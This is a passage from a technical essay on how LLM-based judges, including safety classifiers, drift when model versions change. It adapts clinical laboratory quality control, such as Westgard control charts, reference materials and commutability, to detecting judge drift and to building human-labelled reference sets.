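Gemma's average score hardly moved on the larger pool, and the shift was not statistically significant. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Zhang and Yang take this reversal as a sign that the ranking of proposals had changed. The reversal doesn't prove this, because a judge that kept the same ranking but spread its scores more widely would also mark weak proposals down and strong ones up.

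The rankings provide better evidence. The new version changed 39% of the top group, and rerunning the same version would have explained only about 4 percentage points of that. Adjusting the cutoff can't correct a changed order, so a tester would have to rescore the old outputs. The new order may be an improvement, since Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones almost four times as well as Gemma 3.

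#### Lost resolution

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the larger pool the same score. It had apparently still read the proposals, because its written comments were specific to each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones better than the old version's. It failed when it turned its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model assessed code reviews.

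A new cutoff would not correct the judge, because 93% of the scores have the same value and any cutoff would flag or pass almost everything. The average shift of 0.45 standard deviations would therefore be a misleading summary, since it suggests that the judge is only too lenient. The old version was not a good judge either, since rerunning the same version would have replaced about 45% of the top group, compared with the 59% replaced when the version changed.

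Zhang and Yang tested whether these differences arise because newer models know more. They gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The notes reduced the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A language model wrote the notes, so better ones from experts might have had more effect.

### Newer judges are not always stricter

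In Zhang and Yang's study, newer models were not consistently stricter. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but Qwen became more lenient even though it got better at spotting flawed proposals. DeepSeek's pro model was also more lenient than flash, although those are different product tiers rather than successive versions.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found much larger changes when language models reviewed papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The share of papers rated for acceptance fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, released seven months apart (183 papers), and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen (60 papers). OpenAI's models rated few papers for acceptance in any version.

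On a smaller sample, Claude's acceptance share fell from 82% for Opus 4.6 to 46% for 4.7, rose to 54% for 4.8, then fell to 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5. Human reviewers rated 31% of the same papers for acceptance, so by that standard Opus 4.6 was far too lenient and 5.5 was too strict.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 across 57 papers, but their acceptance shares differed by 44 percentage points. The rating scale helps explain this gap. Guo asked for ratings from 1 to 4 and counted 3 and 4 as acceptance, and the 20 models in the study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Nearly every rating was therefore next to the cutoff, where a modest change in severity could reverse the verdict. A safety judge whose scores cluster around its cutoff would have the same weakness.

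Clearer instructions did not remove the difference. When Guo told Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 that about 30% of papers are accepted, their acceptance rates still differed by 79 points. Guo also removed the scores from each model's reviews and had both models rate the remaining text without seeing the paper. Replacing Opus 4.6's comments with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, both on average across the two models and when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating. After the reviews were rewritten to remove evaluative wording, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses and found that the papers supported 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

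Opus 5.5 seems to have become stricter partly because it found more real weaknesses. A newer safety judge might likewise flag more responses because it notices harmful details that the old one missed. It would be a better judge, but switching to it would still create a false upward trend in harm.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study, found that changes of version also affected essay marks. Twelve language models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, marked 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Severity changed in all five pairs, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If a school had switched between the two models with the largest difference from one year to the next, its students' marks could have fallen sharply even if their writing had not become worse.

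Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while agreement with human marks stayed the same, which would make the change hard to notice. The prediction was wrong for four of the five pairs. The agreement measure was a form of kappa that penalises a judge for marking consistently high or low, so it would often detect a change in severity. Correlation would have been less useful, because all the judges' correlations with human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56 even though their average severity differed by up to 219 points.

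Upgrading a judge may not measurably improve its accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model and four sizes of Qwen3 as judges. The judges chose the better of two answers on three datasets and graded single answers on a fourth. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before. The only clear gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, which raised accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 62%.

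Despite the MiniMax result, the releases may have given different verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang used McNemar's test, which would find no difference if each version were right on 50 answers that the other got wrong, even though 100 verdicts had changed.

### When the judge stays the same but the outputs change

Keeping the same judge prevents judge drift, but it doesn't guarantee that results stay comparable. The judge may become less accurate as the models it assesses change.

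In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult maths problems. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell for all three judging models and all three training methods.

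Outdated training data must explain part of the drop in performance, because judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on the same test. Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. The problem was smaller in the other direction, since judges trained on newer answers could usually still assess older ones.

The study covered maths and general knowledge, but a safety classifier could also become less accurate over time. One trained on crude harmful responses might miss harm in the more polished writing of newer models. The reported rate of harmful responses would then fall even if the true rate had not.

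A simple phrase matcher can miss refusals when the model it tests changes. For their monitoring system, Dai and colleagues asked chatbots to repeat passages from Wikipedia and built a separate list of refusal phrases for each model. GPT-4.1's refusals were always ordinary sentences, but GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message that matches nothing on GPT-4.1's list. A tester who kept using the old list would have missed those refusals and overestimated GPT-5's willingness to comply.

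## Detecting a changed judge with control items

Control items are fixed outputs that a judge re-scores at intervals, and they can show whether the judge has changed. Most language-model judges' scores vary a little from run to run, so the tester has to decide how large a difference indicates a real change. Clinical laboratories have worked on the same problem since the 1950s.

### Control charts in laboratories

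According to Westgard's *QC Past, Present and Future* (2011), the use of control samples in laboratories took shape in 1952, when Henry and Segalove recommended pooling patients' samples to make a long-lasting control. If the instrument hasn't changed, its readings of the control should keep scattering around the same value.

Barry's *The Levey-Jennings Control Chart* gives an example for cholesterol testing. The laboratory first measures a control sample at least 20 times over at least 10 days. In the example, the mean is 200 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 4 mg/dL. Staff then plot each new reading on a Levey-Jennings chart, a graph of readings over time with horizontal lines at the mean and at two and three standard deviations on either side. The outer lines are at 188 and 212 mg/dL, so the laboratory would not report patients' results after a control reading of 213.

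The limits have to reflect how much the instrument itself varies. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, therefore advise laboratories to measure their own mean and standard deviation and to use the manufacturer's printed values only as a guide.

On early charts, any reading more than two standard deviations from the mean counted as a failure. About 5% of readings from a properly working instrument fall outside those limits, so with two controls per run, about 9% of runs raise a false alarm. Limits at three standard deviations cause few false alarms but miss smaller errors. In 1981, James Westgard and colleagues published a compromise in which a reading beyond two standard deviations is only a warning, and several stricter rules decide whether to reject the run. The table gives the main rules, as Westgard defines them in *"Westgard Rules"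 and Multirules*, and the type of error each usually indicates.

| Rule | Reject the run if | Usual type of error |
|---|---|---|
| $1_{3s}$ | one reading is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | random |
| $2_{2s}$ | two readings in a row are beyond the same 2-standard-deviation limit | systematic |
| $R_{4s}$ | within one run, one control is above +2 standard deviations and another is below −2 | random |
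| $4_{1s}$ | four readings in a row are beyond the same 1-standard-deviation limit | systematic |
| $10_x$ | ten readings in a row are on the same side of the mean | systematic |

A systematic error, such as poor calibration, pushes readings in one direction, while a random error makes them more scattered. The rule that was violated is only a clue to the type of error, particularly for the $1_{3s}$ rule. Westgard, in *QC – The Multirule Interpretation*, says that a $1_{3s}$ violation usually means random error, but *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* lists it as a sign of either type.

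After an alarm, staff measure a fresh vial of the control, in case the old one has spoiled. If the problem persists, they stop reporting results and fix the cause. Gruber and colleagues recommend that staff then retest patients' samples in batches of ten, working backwards until a whole batch needs no correction.

### Charting a safety judge

Suppose a tester has 200 control items. In 20 baseline runs on different days, the judge flags 80 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The three-standard-deviation limits are 75.5 and 84.5. If the judge flags 86 in a later run, the total is four standard deviations above the mean, so the run is out of control.

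The tester would miss this if they took the limits from the binomial formula, which is commonly used to calculate the uncertainty in a flagging rate. That formula gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}$, or 6.9, and limits of about 59 and 101. It describes how much the total would vary if the tester drew 200 new outputs for every run. But the control items are fixed, so the limits should reflect only the judge's own variation.

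Let $p_i$ be the chance that the judge flags item $i$ in any one run, and $\bar p$ the average of these chances across all $n$ items. The binomial variance has two parts:

$$n\bar p(1-\bar p) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first part is the judge's run-to-run variation, assuming its verdicts vary independently across items. The second comes from differences between items, which are the same in every run. In the example, the total of 48 splits into 2.25 and 45.75, so about 95% of the binomial variance is irrelevant to detecting a changed judge. A judge would have a standard deviation of 1.5 if its verdicts on nine items were fair coin tosses and its verdicts on the other 191 never changed.

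Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the totals are roughly normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be from 1.1 to 2.2, and at 2.2 a total of 86 would be only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The tester should therefore follow an alarm with several more runs and compare their average with the baseline. A single normal rerun doesn't rule out a modest shift, because a judge that has shifted modestly will often still produce a total inside the limits.

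The other Westgard rules can catch smaller shifts. Totals of 82, 83, 82 and 82 are inside the limits, but all four are more than one standard deviation above the mean, which breaks the $4_{1s}$ rule. Staff following Westgard's protocol for paper charts would miss this, because they check the other rules only after a reading passes two standard deviations. A program can avoid this problem by checking every rule on every run.

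The rules' diagnoses apply less well to judges. Suppose a tester keeps separate control sets for violence and fraud, and the judge flags unusually many violence items and unusually few fraud items. A laboratory would suspect random error under the $R_{4s}$ rule. With a judge, a developer may have changed the criterion, which would produce the same pattern on every run. Keeping a separate chart for each category also produces more false alarms. With 14 hazard categories and limits at two standard deviations, an unchanged judge would set off at least one alarm in about half of all runs.

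A phrase matcher needs no chart, because any changed verdict means that someone has altered the list, the code or the items.

Gruber and colleagues recommend that at least one control be close to the value at which doctors make a decision. For a safety judge, that means an item close to the cutoff. Most updates would not change the verdicts on blatant harm and plain refusals, so a set made up only of those would rarely reveal a change. Borderline items are more sensitive, but their verdicts also flip by chance, which widens the limits.

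Some proposals for monitoring judges use a fixed tolerance instead. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends re-running fixed cases and raising an alert when performance deviates from the baseline by more than 5%. In the example, that would allow 76 to 84 flags, close to the three-standard-deviation limits. But if the judge's standard deviation were 4 instead of 1.5, the same tolerance would cause a false alarm in roughly a quarter of runs. A fixed tolerance is more useful for deciding whether a confirmed change is large enough to matter. Laboratories make that decision separately, using limits based on how large an error must be to affect treatment.

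### Counting changed verdicts

The judge can change while the total stays the same. If an update makes it flag ten items that it used to pass and pass ten that it used to flag, the total stays at 80.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a real example with quality scores. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of about 1,500 chatbot answers, the average correctness score changed by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the answers. Comparing the averages alone would have missed these differences, though some of them may be run-to-run variation.

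The tester can fix this by recording the judge's usual verdict on each item during the baseline runs, then counting how many verdicts differ from it in each later run and plotting that count on a separate chart. If the judge is equally likely to flag or pass nine of the items, a normal run differs from the usual verdicts on four or five. If the judge then started flagging ten stable items and stopped flagging ten others, the count would rise to about 25, far outside any reasonable limit. The tester could also record the direction and subject of each change to see whether, say, the new flags were all on jokes about violence.

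### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Companies often use a judge to monitor a live AI product. Li's method lets them use control items to tell whether a fall in the average score comes from the product or the judge.

In Li's set-up, a cheap model scores every response and a stronger, more expensive one scores a sample. A main monitor combines the scores and raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen on any topic. The alarm is reliable only if the stronger judge hasn't changed.

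To check that, the tester sets aside 200 items with human ratings before monitoring begins, and the stronger judge scores them all. Then, after every fifth live response, the current version of that judge re-scores one of the 200, chosen at random. If $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the human rating, both from 0 to 1, the gap between them is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human raters agree. The baseline $g_0$ is the original judge's average gap over all 200 items. Changes to the product can't affect the gap, because the control items and their ratings are fixed.

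The human ratings aren't needed to detect a change. Since $h$ is the same before and after, the average gap moves only when the judge's average score moves. The ratings can make the test more sensitive by removing some of the variation between items, and they show whether the new version is closer to human opinion.

#### A test that allows constant checking

Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, each re-scored item multiplies the stake by

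$$1 + \lambda(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bets make no profit on average. If the judge has become stricter, the gaps tend to fall below the baseline and the stake grows. With a baseline of 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the stake by 1.1, and 49 such results in a row would take it past 100.

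By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and is placed on fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. On a dataset with five qualities to rate, Li runs ten of these tests, one in each direction for each quality, and raises an alarm if any stake reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if someone checks after every item.

Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, and 27 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm about 75% of the time. Li applied a z-test to a moving window of recent results after every re-scored item, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's own test.

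Control charts accumulate false alarms in the same way. With one run a day and limits at three standard deviations, an unchanged judge would probably set off at least one alarm within a year. Laboratories can tolerate these alarms because checking a fresh vial is easy, and rerunning 200 control items is usually easy too.

#### Assigning the alarm

A simple rule attributes each alarm to either the judge or the product. If the control items trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of responses afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the main monitor triggers an alarm and the control items trigger no alarm before that window ends, the rule attributes the change to the product. The main risk is that a stricter judge sets off the main monitor long before enough control items have been scored to reveal the cause.

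Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Each simulated stream had 1,200 responses, with any change coming at response 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the rule raised an alarm and attributed it to the judge in all 60 streams. Two of those alarms apparently came before the change, because a separate comparison gives a detection rate of 97%. Detection typically took about 500 responses, or 100 re-scored items. With only 50 control items, re-scored a quarter as often, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 streams.

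Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash was a poor test of whether the rule can tell a changed judge from a changed product. Gemini 3.5 Flash was more lenient overall, and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so the change was unlikely to be attributed to the product. In a harder test, Li told Gemini 3.1 Pro to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. With a window of 300 responses, the rule identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 streams and the product in the other 10. With a window of 50, it wrongly identified the product in 29.

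In half of the 120 streams, the product had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the right answer there because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. So in 53 of the 110 successes, the rule gave no warning of a real decline in the product. A tester who gets the answer "judge" still has to check the product with a judge that hasn't changed.

Results were similar on a second dataset, which contained text summaries. The rule detected the replacement model in 50 of 60 streams and correctly attributed the change to the stricter prompt in all 120. The abstract reports 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt, but the results table covers only 120 streams.

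Neither dataset concerns safety. The test would remain valid for harmful-or-safe verdicts because it requires only that scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. However, nobody has shown how many control items it would need for them. The test tracks an average, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Li also treats the original judge's stored scores as exact. If a judge's scores vary between runs, rescoring the same items would give a slightly different average, and a test that runs for long enough could flag this difference as drift. Averaging several baseline runs would reduce the problem.

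### Auditing a new judge before switching

Control items are also useful when a tester plans to replace a judge. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which the old and new versions score the same items, some known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The tester asks three questions in order, one for each way Zhang and Yang found that a new version can differ from the old one.

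| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling items apart? | More than half the items get the same score, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order of the items changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeat runs of either version do | Rescore old outputs, or keep the old judge |
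| Has only the severity changed? | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions differ | Calibrate the scores |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of hosted models. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of decisions on the control items differed, so they recommended calibration. On a larger set of 220 proposals, 33% of decisions differed, and calibrating with the control items reduced this to 19%.

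The second question is probably too strict as written. Zhang and Yang measured repeat-run variation for four pairs of judges, and the rankings changed by more than that variation in all four. For the GPT pair, the two versions correlated at 0.85, while repeat runs of each version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. Under this rule, the tester would have had to rescore and would never have reached calibration. Zhang and Yang recommended calibration because their trial applied only the thresholds for the first and third questions. A tester could allow a small margin before deciding that the order has changed.

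The first trigger also needs adapting for safety judges. If a judge returns only "harmful" or "safe", at least half the items always get the same verdict, so the trigger would fire for almost every judge. Even a judge that returns scores could set off the trigger by correctly giving most harmless items the lowest score. A fairer check would compare the spread of the new judge's scores with the old judge's on a set balanced between harmful and safe items.

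The audit can be small if the new judge works properly. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 items were usually enough, as long as the tester deliberately included both sound and flawed ones. They recommend a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

### What control items cannot detect

Control items reveal changes only in the kinds of output they include. If an update affects 1% of outputs, a random set of 200 control items has a 13% chance of containing none of the affected kind. If it contains two, the number of flags can change by at most two, which is well inside the limits in the example. Li's test has a similar weakness because it pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a change in how the judge handles only one. A tester who cares about a rare hazard needs a separate group of control items for it. It is also unclear whether control items behave like ordinary outputs.

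Control items can also miss changes that come and go between checks. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a clot in an instrument's pipette, which may spoil a few patients' results and disappear before the next control measurement. Similarly, a hosted judge could give different verdicts for an hour while its provider tests a new filter. Mixing control items in with ordinary outputs, as Li does, shortens the gaps between checks, but a brief change could still fall within one.

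An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have updated the model, a colleague may have edited the prompt, or the program that reads the judge's answers may have failed. The tester should first confirm that the judge received exactly the same text and settings as before, then read some of its raw answers.

A tester who finds the cause may still be unable to undo the change. A laboratory can recalibrate its instrument and retest the affected samples. But if a provider has withdrawn the old version of a hosted judge, the tester can only rescore the saved outputs with the new version.

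Control items also give no warning when the judge stays the same but the target models start writing in ways that it handles badly. And if a judge has always passed harmful instructions written as stories, it will keep passing them, and its steady results on the control items won't reveal the error.

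## Reference sets with known labels

A tester needs outputs with known correct labels to find errors that a judge has always made. Laboratories use reference materials for the same purpose.

### What a laboratory reference material provides

When a producer sells vials of blood serum as a certified reference material, the vials must be homogeneous, meaning that they all give the same reading, and their contents must be stable. The certificate must state a value, with its uncertainty, for the property of interest. It must also document the value's traceability, which is an unbroken chain of calibrations connecting it to a higher reference.

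The HbA1c blood test shows what such materials can achieve. It measures how much of a patient's haemoglobin has glucose attached, which reflects their average blood glucose over the previous few months. According to English and Lenters-Westra's *HbA1c method performance*, results from different laboratories had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of more than 20% before 1993. With a coefficient of 20% and an average reading of 7% for a blood sample, about a third of laboratories would have reported less than 5.6% or more than 8.4%.

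*College of American Pathologists (CAP) GH5 Survey Data* (Rohlfing, 2026) reports a coefficient of variation of 2.5% to 2.7% in HbA1c results across about 2,500 laboratories. About two thirds of them would now report an HbA1c between 6.8% and 7.2% for the same patient.

The first step was to choose a common reference. A large trial had shown in 1993 that HbA1c levels predict the complications of diabetes, so a US programme, the NGSP, adopted the trial's measurement method in 1996. Because other substances interfered with the method, its readings were about two percentage points too high. Laboratories that followed it agreed with each other but all overstated the amount of HbA1c. Their results were still useful because doctors knew how the trial's readings related to patients' health.

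In 2002 a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) published a more specific reference method, along with purified materials to calibrate it. A network of 21 laboratories now uses that method to assign values to pools of donated blood. Manufacturers use the pools to set the values of their own calibrators, and laboratories use those calibrators to adjust their instruments.

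Reference materials account for only part of the improvement. Some of the early spread arose because laboratories reported different quantities under similar names, and instruments have also improved. In Rohlfing's figures, the coefficient was still 3.5% to 4.2% in 2010, years after the reference system was in place.

Laboratories still disagree on borderline cases. One sample in the 2026 survey had a reference value of 6.34%, just under the 6.5% cutoff for diagnosing diabetes. Given the spread of results, roughly one laboratory in seven would have measured it at or above the cutoff.

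Safety testers could agree on a reference criterion, as the NGSP agreed on a reference method. But they have no equivalent of the diabetes trial, so it would be hard to tell how much real injury a given difference in the rate of responses judged harmful represents.

### When the property is a category

The label "harmful" is a category, not a quantity like HbA1c. ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024) covers materials whose certified property is a category, such as the species of a maple tree. ISO distinguishes nominal properties, whose values can only be the same or different, from ordinal ones, whose values have an order but no meaningful distances between them. Cancer stages are ordinal because stage IV is worse than stage II, but not twice as bad.

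A harmful-or-safe label is nominal, and a harm rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal. A researcher who averages the harm ratings, or squares the differences between them to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, which may not be true.

The usual requirements for uncertainty and traceability need adapting for categories. The standard guide to measurement uncertainty has no method for a value that isn't a number, so ISO allows producers to state a probability or a level of confidence instead. Traceability usually means a chain of calibrations, which a category can't have, so ISO describes a documented chain of qualitative comparisons.

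For safety labels, the chain could start with a written criterion and a few hundred outputs that an expert panel has labelled and discussed. Trained annotators would label a larger set after showing that they could reproduce the panel's labels, and testers would check judges against that set. If two reference sets gave a judge different error rates, testers could use the records to find out whether the difference came from the criterion, the panel or the annotators.

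ISO also recognises values based on provenance, meaning a documented origin. The failures that Apollo Research planted in agents' records have labels of this kind. For example, the testers know that a password is exposed because they exposed it, although this doesn't establish how serious the failure is.

Homogeneity is easy to achieve with text because every copy of a file is identical. But two testers can send different text to a judge if only one of them includes the request or cuts off long responses, so a reference set should specify the exact input. The text doesn't degrade over time, but its label can become outdated if the criterion changes.

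### Commutability

A reference material can have a correct value and still not be useful. The producer may have frozen, purified or diluted it, and these changes may affect an instrument's reading. NGSP's *Background* describes early attempts to standardise HbA1c with a "universal calibrator", which worked for some methods but failed for others because processed materials behaved differently from patients' blood.

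A reference material is commutable for two measurement procedures if their results relate to each other on it in the same way as on patients' samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs* that a material can be commutable for one pair of procedures and not for another.

Using a non-commutable material can have serious consequences. English and Lenters-Westra describe a 2014 evaluation in which three of seven portable HbA1c instruments had a commutability problem with the frozen IFCC calibrator. After being calibrated with it, the three instruments read too low on fresh blood. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* reports an extreme case for a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. Processing the survey materials had distorted comparisons between tests by −83% to 944%,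 while pools of ordinary human serum were commutable for every test. A survey using the processed materials could have reported large disagreements that didn't exist for patients.

#### The difference in bias

The IFCC's working group on commutability published a three-part guide in 2018. In *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, Miller, Schimmel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measure the reference material and a panel of patients' samples with every procedure that will use the material. In *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, Nilsson, Budd and colleagues compare the difference between two procedures' results on the material with the difference on the patients' samples.

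The same test works for judges. Suppose judge B flags 2 percentage points more of a reference set than judge A does, but 12 points more of ordinary outputs. The difference in bias is

$$D = d_{\text{ref}} - d_{\text{ord}} = 2 - 12 = -10$$

If a tester used the reference set to correct judge B by 2 points, a gap of 10 points would remain on ordinary outputs. Anyone who checked the judges only on the reference set would think they agreed. In practice, the tester would probably raise judge B's cutoff, and the effect on ordinary outputs would depend on how many of them scored close to that cutoff.

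The tester also needs to know how precise the estimate is. If only judge B flags $b$ of $n$ outputs and only judge A flags $c$, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the reference set has 400 items, with discordant counts of 20 and 12, and the tester also has 1,000 ordinary outputs, with discordant counts of 140 and 20. The net differences are 2 and 12 points, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.2 points. The size of the difference in bias is therefore estimated at 10 points, with a combined standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from about 6 to 14 points.

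The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 3 points, the whole interval is outside it, and the set is not commutable for these judges. With a reference set of only 50 items and counts of 3 and 2, the gap would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from about 1 to 19, so the result would be indeterminate and the tester would need more items.

Older methods set the limit from the scatter of the patients' samples, so a noisy pair of instruments had a wider limit and a material could pass more easily. Miller and colleagues recommend a single limit for all pairs, based on the size of error that would affect medical decisions. For judges, the limit could be the smallest difference in harmful rates that would change a decision about releasing a model.

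#### A gap that comes from the mix of items

Gaps of 2 and 12 points could also arise when the judges treat each kind of output in the same way in both places. Suppose judge B flags 12 points more of safe outputs than judge A, but 8 points fewer of harmful ones. On a reference set that is half harmful, the gap is

$$0.5 \times 12 - 0.5 \times 8 = 2$$

It is close to 12 on ordinary outputs, nearly all of which are safe. The reference set would be perfectly informative if the tester compared the judges separately on harmful and safe items, then weighted the results to match the mix in ordinary outputs. Laboratories avoid a similar confusion by choosing patient samples with concentrations close to the reference material's.

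For judges, this comparison requires people to label some ordinary outputs too. The 160 outputs on which the judges disagreed are the best place to start, because the whole gap comes from them.

#### Judges that measure different things

A commutable material can't align procedures that measure different substances. *Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018), from the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine, says that results from the procedures in a commutability study must be correlated. Many pairs of safety judges would probably not meet that condition. The StrongREJECT rubric and the Claude judge in Jeon and colleagues' study barely agreed beyond chance, so adjusting their severity on a shared set would not remove most of their disagreement. The testers would first have to give both judges the same criterion.

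JCTLM also describes a more direct test from the third part of the IFCC guide. Researchers calibrate every procedure with the material, then check whether the procedures' results for patients agree. In the published example, six of seven procedures met the limit. A safety tester could set each judge's cutoff on the reference set, then check whether the judges flag ordinary outputs at similar rates. This would be easy for judges that return scores.

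Reference sets for judges may often fail these tests. Their builders tend to use short, clear or deliberately constructed outputs, or outputs from older target models. For example, the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 looked larger on Zhang and Yang's small set, in which half the items had known quality, than on the general pool.

### How far people disagree about safety labels

Reference labels usually come from people, who also disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of users' requests on a four-point scale. Among 945 pairs of ratings of the same requests, both annotators chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% and "completely safe" in 15.6%. In the remaining pairs, about 60%, at least one annotator chose an intermediate rating or the two chose opposite extremes. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which the paper takes as evidence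 that annotators seldom disagree about whether a request is safe or harmful. But the two middle categories are also neighbours, and if the boundary between safe and harmful runs between them, annotators who split between those two disagree about exactly that.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) covers responses, which are closer to what safety judges assess. Three people each labelled 152 responses, half of which an automated judge had flagged.

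| | Called safe, of 76 the judge flagged | Called unsafe, of 76 the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Annotator 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 15 | 3 |

The judge's precision would be 93% by annotator 2's labels and 80% by annotator 3's. Among the responses the judge passed, annotator 3 also labelled more as unsafe, so annotator 3 was not simply more lenient. The paper concludes that the judge is stricter than people, and all three annotators' labels support this, but the judge's estimated error rate depends heavily on who did the labelling. Any correction that uses such a rate therefore also depends on the choice of annotator.

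Models that stand in for human annotators also disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The paper suggests that relabelling the dataset with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, or more. It extrapolates this estimate from models to people, relying on earlier findings that people disagree more than models do.

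Annotators for *SEA-SafeguardBench* classified items as safe, sensitive or harmful. They agreed well on "safe" and "harmful" but much less on "sensitive", partly because any item without a majority automatically became "sensitive". They also agreed less on responses than on requests, so reference sets for output judges may need more annotators than published figures for requests suggest.

Some disagreements are mistakes that more annotators or a second look would correct, but others persist because people have different experiences and values. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people labelling AI-generated images, draws on earlier research to argue that annotators use personal and social reasoning, so their disagreement carries information about harm. A larger panel would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

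### Building a reference set

The written criterion comes first, and it has to settle the cases that have divided judges. It should specify whether instructions that wouldn't work count as harmful, whether an obvious parody can be misinformation, and how to label a response that apologizes and then complies. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, for example, told annotators to label any refusal as safe. A short pilot helps, because annotators' disagreements show where the criterion is unclear.

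The outputs should cover several target models and every hazard category of interest. With 10 outputs for each pairing of 6 target models and 14 categories, the set would have 840 items. Ten outputs are too few to estimate a judge's error rate for one model and category, but pooling across models gives 60 per category. The sample should include outputs produced with and without an attack on the model, as well as refusals that discuss the harm at length.

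Random sampling would yield few harmful outputs, so a tester may want to select more of the outputs that judges flag. This is reasonable as long as the tester records each output's chance of selection and also samples outputs that every judge passed, because selecting only flagged outputs would hide any harm that all the judges missed. If the tester keeps one in two flagged outputs and one in fifty of the rest, each unflagged output should count 25 times as much as a flagged one in estimates of how a judge would perform on the original outputs.

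Several people with relevant expertise should then label each item without seeing the judges' verdicts. The number of annotators matters most for disputed items. The table shows how often a randomly chosen panel would give a misleading result if 70% of qualified annotators would call an output harmful.

| Annotators | Majority says "safe" | Unanimous either way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 37% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% |
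| 9 | 10% | 4% |

If annotators divide 70 to 30 on an output, a panel of three would still be unanimous more than a third of the time, so agreement among three people is weak evidence that an output is undisputed. Five annotators per output, with more for outputs that split them, would be a sensible compromise.

The label should include each annotator's vote, their reasons and the part of the criterion they relied on. A four-to-one vote may mean that one annotator missed a detail, or that the criterion allows two readings. It doesn't mean there is an 80% probability that the output is harmful. Annotators can often tell which explanation is right by discussing the output after they have labelled it independently. The record should keep the original votes alongside any agreed label.

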